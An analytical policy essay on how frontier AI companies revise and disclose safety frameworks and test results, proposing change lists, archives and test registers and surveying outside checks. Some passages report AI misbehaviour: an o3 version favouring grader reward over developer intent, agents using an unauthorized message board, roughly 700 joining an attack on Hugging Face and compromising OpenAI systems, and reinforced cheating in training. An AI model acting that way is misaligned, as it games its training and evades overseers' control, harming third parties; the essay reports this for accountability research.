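Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic can be fined for breaking this framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is more detailed, and the company said the policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

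In the compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires the justification but not the changelog, so Zhu credits Anthropic with going one step beyond the law. By July 2026 the changelog had seven items across three updates. Two concerned minor terminology, and one introduced early-stage risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The other four revised existing tiers or thresholds, and Anthropic gave a reason for each but didn't say whether it made the framework stricter or looser. In June, for instance, it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", the same phrase it had used for the Responsible Scaling Policy two weeks earlier.

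A reader who wanted to know what that phrase meant could open the redline of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Outsiders can't check the history of the legally required compliance framework, because Anthropic has withdrawn its three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it. Zhu couldn't retrieve those three, but did retrieve every other known version of the documents in the collection.

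Anthropic may simply have wanted to avoid confusion about which legal text was in force. Companies often show only their current terms for that reason. But Anthropic could have kept the old versions online with a clear label, much as it does for the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, objects that Anthropic's compliance framework is "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and suggested that the law would make companies spell out how they evaluate and reduce risks. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

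A reasonable argument for keeping the two documents separate is that a company can set demanding goals in a voluntary policy and be honest when it misses them. If the testing deadline that Anthropic admitted missing in 2024 had been in a legally binding framework, the admission would have been evidence of a violation. That risk would tempt a company to set looser deadlines or keep quiet about missing them.

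SB 53's duty to explain revisions seems to apply mainly to the document the law requires, which contains less than the voluntary policy. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, but SB 53 arguably didn't require the explanation, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy.

That reading isn't certain. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy well. But a developer must publish "a" framework, which suggests it can choose which document counts. The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

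### Proposals for recording every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under current law, Google DeepMind could justify its September 2025 revision in a few paragraphs, whereas an enumeration duty would have required 32 entries, 17 of them marked as weakenings, removals or relocations.

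A redline doesn't state the direction of any change, so Zhu's further argument that it satisfies the duty mechanically isn't quite right. A law would do better to require both a list and a redline. Software can produce a complete redline in seconds, without anyone judging which edits matter. Writing a list takes judgment, so the writer could leave things off it, but readers could use the redline to catch the omissions.

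Permanent archives would be the easiest reform. Each version would stay online at a fixed address with its date, and every edit, even a typo fix, would get a new version number. This would have kept Anthropic's three withdrawn texts available and shown that Meta replaced version 1.1 without changing its label. It would also avoid the argument over which changes count as material, because anyone could mark the differences between two public versions.

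Extending the duty to system cards would be harder, because a new card describes a different model and may not repeat the old tests. A useful rule might require the developer to state, for each safety test in the previous model's card, whether the new model did better or worse, or why the results can't be compared. OpenAI would have had to list the two prompt-injection tests it retired and explain why. The rule could also require developers to run the previous model on the new version of a few important tests, as OpenAI did when it retested GPT-6 Astra, so that they couldn't avoid comparison by redesigning their tests. Illinois's machine-readable summaries could help by letting software compare results between releases, but only for catastrophic risks.

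Gallagher wants the law to also cover what the frameworks contain. The article identifies three gaps: weak minimum standards, no independent way to verify that companies follow their frameworks, and nothing to stop companies from weakening commitments that become inconvenient. Requiring companies to list their changes wouldn't close any of these gaps, since a company could weaken 50 commitments and still comply by listing them all accurately.

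Gallagher's model is financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a related system, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. Dean Ball has argued against detailed rules, saying that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. If he is right, the case for recording changes is stronger, because the public needs a reliable way to see how companies use their freedom to revise their own rules.

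### A model entry

Microsoft's change to its review interval shows how little a duty to list changes would require. The entry below uses the two texts Zhu quotes and assumes that Microsoft's line about "update cadence" refers to its commitment on the review interval.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Regular review of the framework |
| Old text | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of possible improvements |
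| New text | "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" of possible improvements |
| Direction | Weaker. The longest gap allowed between reviews doubles from six months to twelve. |
| Reason | To align with regulatory obligations, which require a yearly review |
| Date | February 2026 |

Microsoft's own changelog doesn't make clear which commitment changed or in which direction. This entry makes both clear and lets readers judge the reason for the change. California and the EU code each require a review at least once a year, so a company that reviews its framework every six months already complies. Microsoft lengthened the interval to the legal maximum, which may be sensible, but the phrase "align with regulatory obligations" makes the change sound compulsory.

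### Would it work?

Listing every change would be a small amount of work for companies of this size, though they might object that it is too much. The entry above is about 65 words long, including its labels. At that length, all 392 material changes in Zhu's eight revisions would take about 25,000 words, and the companies already wrote about 26,000 words on those revisions. The real total would be higher because many commitments are longer than Microsoft's. Microsoft would have to write several times as much as it did, while Anthropic could have covered its February 2026 rewrite in less than half the words it used.

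Security is a weaker objection to listing changes in frameworks than in system cards. The old and new versions of a framework are normally both public at some point, so a list of the differences gives an attacker nothing new. If a company has redacted part of a framework, it could follow the existing rule in SB 53, which requires it to describe the nature of the redaction, explain the reason where that is safe, and keep the full text for five years. An entry in a system card could do harm if it revealed exactly which attack had started to work. The company could instead report that resistance to a broad class of attacks had fallen and give the details only to regulators.

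People will also disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54 strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. A list would need to label these "mixed" and state both effects. Most cases seem easier. The two additional models that coded Zhu's sample reached an agreement score of 0.92 with Zhu's codes on the direction of a change, compared with about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it. They were following Zhu's codebook, so companies and their critics would probably agree less often. But a wrong label would do limited damage if the old and new texts were beside it.

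Some evidence supports the objection that companies would merely tick boxes. In medicine, a 2007 US law requires the National Institutes of Health to keep earlier versions of clinical trial entries in a public registry and let users track the changes. This matters because researchers can make a disappointing treatment look successful by switching the outcome they had planned to measure. In a 2019 study, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the original plans in protocols and registry entries. They found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter in 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of those letters.

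Public trial records didn't stop researchers from changing their outcomes without saying so, and journals often left the reports uncorrected, but the records let outsiders prove what had happened. Frontier AI should be easier to police in one way. Researchers register many thousands of trials, while a dozen AI companies revise their frameworks a few times a year, so one or two people at a regulator could read every revision.

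Requiring companies to list every change would also make the existing ban on misleading statements more useful. A company that leaves a change that weakens safety out of a voluntary changelog may not have said anything false. If the law required a complete list, the same omission would violate that requirement, and labelling the change as an improvement could count as a misleading statement. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents could report either one to the Attorney General, because SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law.

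The hardest objection to answer is that requiring companies to list the commitments they weaken would lead them to promise less. Under the state laws, they already risk a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. The embarrassment of publishing such a list would give them another. A company could write "we will evaluate our models regularly" from the start, and would then never have to announce a change from evaluating every three months to every six.

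The duty would penalize companies only for hiding that they had weakened a commitment, so they could still correct a bad one as long as they said so. It would also apply to companies that replace precise commitments with vague ones, as xAI did when it dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. But it wouldn't help with a framework that was vague from the start. For that, the law has to require a minimum level of detail. New York's law begins to do this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each required subject. The California and Illinois laws leave out those words. New York's new office will have to decide how much detail is enough.

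## What outside checks can reveal

Even if a law requires a company to list every change, the company still writes the list, so outsiders need a way to check it. Anyone can compare two published texts, and anyone with an account can prompt a model. But finding a test that the company ran and never published requires access to internal records. The table starts with the checks that need no permission from the company.

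| Check | What goes in | What it can show | What it misses | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | Saved copies of public documents | Every edit to the wording | Anything the company never published | The Midas Project, page monitors, Zhu |
| Repeating a test | A fixed set of private prompts | Whether a measured behavior got better or worse | Behavior the prompts don't cover | Academic researchers, occasionally |
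| Detecting a change | Many answers to ordinary prompts | That a model's answers have shifted | Whether the shift is an improvement | Academic researchers |
| Double-blind testing | Encrypted prompts and an encrypted model | The same as a repeated test, with less risk of leaking the prompts | Results the parties keep confidential | Google and outside testers, in a 2026 pilot |
| Embedded assessment | Internal records, unreleased models, interviews | Unpublished tests and decisions | Questions outside the agreed scope | METR at Anthropic, four groups at OpenAI |
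| Whistleblowing | What an employee knows | Facts the company withheld | Anything nobody reports | Individual employees |

### Comparing published texts

Researchers can compare two versions of a document only if someone saved the old one before the company replaced it. The Internet Archive saves copies of much of the web at intervals. Researchers can then check for changes with a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If two downloads labelled version 1.1 of Meta's framework have different hashes, the file has changed without a new version number. Zhu published a hash for each framework file so that others can confirm they have the same text.

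A new hash doesn't show what changed. Exporting the same words to a new PDF usually changes the hash too, so it helps to also extract and compare the text. The date of a change can also be uncertain. If an archive's copies of a page from the 1st and the 28th of a month differ, the company could have edited the page on any day in between, or edited it twice and reversed one of the edits.

Automatic monitors narrow that window by checking pages every day, but they also log many changes that aren't meaningful edits. On September 5, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework. The word "Loading…" had disappeared, and a message about the browser not supporting video had replaced a link to an article. Five days later, ConductAtlas logged that "Loading…" had disappeared again, along with the same change to the page title as before. The word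 must have come back in between, so the software was probably recording how much of the page had loaded when it made each copy.

ConductAtlas rated both changes as low in severity, which is fair. But in its summary of the first, it also said that the framework itself hadn't substantively changed, and its comparison couldn't show that. It had compared versions of a short announcement that linked to the framework. If OpenAI had replaced the linked document, the announcement would have looked the same.

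Reviewers can lose a lot of time to irrelevant changes. ConductAtlas's version numbers rose by 166 between September 4 and September 10. If it numbers its copies in sequence, it saved about 28 a day across all the pages it follows. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than four hours a day. Ignoring short edits would save time but miss some of the most important changes, since Meta narrowed its framework by deleting two words. A better filter would ignore menus and loading messages, wait until a change appears in two copies in a row, and follow links to the documents themselves.

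The Midas Project's Watchtower depends more on human judgment. Gallagher describes it as tracking violations of safety policies as well as changes to them, and finding violations takes more than comparing texts. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think update, for instance, the wording of the rule hadn't changed, and the group had to ask Google whether it had followed it. Zhu points out that Watchtower doesn't define a measure or test whether unannounced changes go mostly in one direction. A watchdog also has more reason to write up a weakening than an improvement, so its log would be a poor sample for comparing how often companies announce each.

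### Asking a model the same questions again

Readers can compare two versions of a model by asking both the same questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Out of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 answered 21 directly in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June.

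GPT-3.5's rate quadrupled, but if we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in ten. Serious failures are usually rare, so detecting a rise takes far more than 100 questions.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of a certain kind of request, and its next version gives them to 4%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of requests needed per version is

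n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.04 and p is their average, 0.03. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Both square roots come to about 0.241, so

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.241 + 0.84 × 0.241)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The tester would expect about 23 harmful answers from the old version and 46 from the new one. With only 500 requests per version, the chance of detecting the rise falls to just under half. A company that ran the smaller test could truthfully report "no significant change" even though harmful answers had doubled.

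Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed. If the new version fails on every request the old one failed on, plus an equal number of others, about 390 requests are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, using the same requests doesn't reduce the number. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

Testing more categories of harm takes more requests per category. A tester who checks 12 separate categories, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model hasn't changed. Correcting for this takes about 2,000 requests per category for each version. If the grader also wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the single-category example needs about 1,500 requests instead of 1,140. Testers also need to use the same grader for both versions, because a stricter grader could make one version look less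 safe than the other.

A repeated test detects only the failures it was written to find. A test of how a model responds to harmful requests, for example, might have missed GPT-4o's flattery.

### Detecting that a model has changed at all

Outsiders can also test whether the model behind an interface has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, does this by comparing two samples of text. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the original model, and later several more from the interface. Software then measures how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different samples should be about as similar as answers from the same one. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the software can pool the answers, split them at random and measure again, repeating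 this many times.

The best test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, with an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones and could detect a change as small as one step of further training. The researchers asked a model for a single token (a word or piece of a word) many times and averaged the probabilities it gave each possible token. The method works only where the company's interface reports those probabilities.

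Neither method shows whether a model became safer, since a detected change could mean that the model became more careful or that the company compressed it to save money. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag an unchanged model about 18 times a year. These methods are probably most useful for deciding when to send the 1,140 private requests. A tester could run an inexpensive check for changes every day and send the requests only after a second sample confirms an alarm.

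### Testing without revealing the questions

A private test set becomes less reliable with use. To test a proprietary model through its ordinary interface, an evaluator has to send the company the prompts in readable form. The company may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't confirm that they stay out of its training data. If they don't, a later version may pass because it was trained on the test, and its higher score could hide a regression.

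*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this that Google DeepMind and several partners tried in August 2026. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads the prompts to a secure enclave, part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that the machine's operator can't read. The chip also signs a hash of the software running there, so both sides can confirm that it is the software they agreed on before sending anything. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they chose beforehand.

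The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had made generally available in July 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing, tested it on prompts that no model had processed before. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime and weapons, including biological and nuclear weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither group's prompts nor the model's responses.

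Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of its design. Rebuilding the model's code from open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to check that it matches the published source. An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not working together to break it. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under evaluation, and its own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

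Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), mentions none of these limits. It states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator’s test prompts". That fairly summarizes the system's purpose, and the post links to the technical report, but the announcement is again more favorable than the full report.

Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore learned a good deal about the method but nothing about how safe the model was. Withholding the results is understandable in a trial of new technology on a model that was already a year old, but the results can be shared while the prompts stay secret. The parties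 already have to decide in advance who will receive the results, and they could have included the public or a regulator.

Running a model in an enclave also doesn't by itself prove that it is the model customers use. Testers could check by sending the same harmless prompts to both and comparing the answers with a test like Gao, Liang and Guestrin's. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead below 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which should get easier with practice. A regulator could eventually require the same private test at each release.

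### Assessors inside the company

All of these checks cover models and documents that a company has chosen to release or submit for testing. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that these checks come too late, because testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development.

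Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it wants to do this work, but it also has some evidence. MINT Research describes an Apollo study of intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Testing only one version would not have revealed this increase.

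On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

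A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them during training, in tests and in internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's review is the closest to checking for selective reporting because it involves reading OpenAI's own tests, but it doesn't necessarily count how many results OpenAI left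 out of its system cards.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the program fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the program as meeting a different set of commitments, under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. It's too early to know whether the pilot will replace the pledge or is a first step towards keeping it. If it replaces the pledge, OpenAI will have announced an improvement without telling readers that it had also weakened a commitment.

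Delays before publication can leave a regression out of the record, even if nobody intends it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before assessors publish. This is sensible, but if the final report covers only the repaired model, readers won't learn that there was a problem or how long it lasted. Assessors should report results from before and after the fix, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

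Apollo negotiated a particularly useful right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the framework with which AVERI launched in January 2026, serves the same purpose with four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would help readers of the annual audits that Illinois will require, because "independently audited" can describe either extreme.

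Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. One claim worth checking would be "our system card includes every safety test on which this model did worse than the last one". Milgrom's argument that companies will disclose everything depends on someone being able to check a claim like that, and an embedded assessor with access to all the test records could do so.

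### How a scope can leave out the main question

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows that the findings of an outside check depend heavily on what the assessor agrees to examine. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers, and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

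Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It excluded how the behavior arose during training, how OpenAI could address it and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The day before it reached the agreement, METR had published a description of a good investigation that included these subjects.

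OpenAI also set the period METR investigated, June 26 to July 13. The company has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. METR didn't investigate either of these. METR also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

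According to MINT Research, OpenAI disclosed in its own report, published the same day as METR's, that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that this behavior "was subsequently reinforced". But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and hadn't agreed to check its claims. The account of how the problem began therefore comes only from OpenAI, though a reader could easily assume that METR's independent investigation had confirmed it.

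The narrow scope had advantages. METR got access while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data when METR asked. A demand to examine the training run might have delayed or ended the work. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgments about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

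METR listed the excluded questions in its report, so readers can see what the evidence doesn't cover. It also marked a passage where OpenAI had removed details of how the main model was trained and used. If METR had published only its findings, its assessment would have seemed much more complete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data.

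Governments don't need to negotiate a scope in the same way. MINT Research reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20 for OpenAI's records on the incident, including its safeguards and internal complaints. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would rather not share, but the public may never see them.

### Employees who report problems

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company ran a test, disliked the result and did not publish it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on critical safety risks report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to update them every month on any investigation. From 2027, the state's Attorney General must also produce a yearly summary of these employees' reports.

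This protection covers only reports of violations of the law and of specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. It would probably not protect a staff member who reported that a launch post had left out a worse result on hateful requests. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing equity they had already earned if they criticized the company.

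Even if whistleblowers were fully protected, their reports couldn't show what share of safety improvements and rollbacks companies announce. People report what alarms them, and they have little reason to report an improvement that a company didn't announce. Whistleblowing is more useful for checking a company's claim that it has disclosed everything, because a single credible report can disprove that claim.

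### A register of changes and tests

Because both versions of each framework were public, Zhu could calculate how many framework changes companies left out. Outsiders don't have a full list of test results. Suppose a system card reports 18 improvements and 2 declines. The company may have run 20 tests and published every result. Or it may have run 40, with 20 improvements and 20 declines, and published 18 of the improvements and 2 of the declines. The card would look the same, but the company would have published all of its declines in the first case and only 10% in the second.

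Researchers have been able to make this comparison in medicine. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published about them. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and 3 were published with their disappointing results. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, while the agency considered only 51% positive.

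The agency's list was useful because companies had entered their trials on it before they knew the results. If a company makes the list afterwards, it can leave off a bad test by calling it an experiment. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published only the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard deviations above their true level by luck. Readers can correct for that only if they know the other 26 were tested.

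No AI company seems to keep a public register of this kind. A minimal one would need the following entries.

| When | What the company records | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before a test | A date and a number in an unbroken sequence | Deleting an entry without leaving a gap |
| Before a test | The exact model version and which safeguards are on | Reporting a protected model's score as an unprotected one's |
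| Before a test | The version of the test, the number of prompts and the grader | Redesigning the test after a bad result |
| Before a test | The older model for comparison, and what counts as worse | Choosing a flattering baseline |
| Before a test | Who will receive the result, and by when | Deciding whether to publish after seeing it |
| After a test | The result for both models, or why the test stopped early | Abandoning a test that is going badly |
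| After a test | Where the company published the result | Counting a table on page 180 as equal to a headline |
| After any change to a policy, safeguard or test | The old and new versions, the date and the direction | Replacing a file without a record |

*Audit Cards* (2025) suggests recording further details about tests by outsiders, including who the auditor was, what access they had and how others reviewed the work. METR's list of excluded questions is a good example of what to record about scope.

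Some entries would have to stay confidential for a while, because they could reveal an unreleased model or a weakness. A company could publish a hash of each such entry immediately and the entry itself later. Anyone could then confirm that the company hadn't rewritten it in the meantime. The entry should include a long random number, or outsiders could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash.

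A hash doesn't prove the company registered every test, though. An embedded assessor could check this by picking test runs at random from the company's computer logs and looking for each one in the register. If the company had left out 5% of its runs, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one omitted run. This assumes the logs are complete, which the assessor would need to check separately.

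Engineers run informal tests all the time, and registering each one would make the important results hard to find. The duty to register could apply to tests of any model the company is considering for release, tests that appeared in the previous system card, and tests that inform a safety decision. This would include the tests in which SecureBio found a problem with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

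The bigger risk is that companies would run fewer tests. A register would remove the doubt that protects silent companies in Dye's model, but only for tests they have run, so the safest way to avoid a bad entry would be to skip the test. Regulators could respond by requiring every developer to repeat a short, fixed list of tests at each release, with enough prompts to detect a doubling in rare failures. Companies could still choose their other tests freely, but dropping a required one would leave a visible gap.
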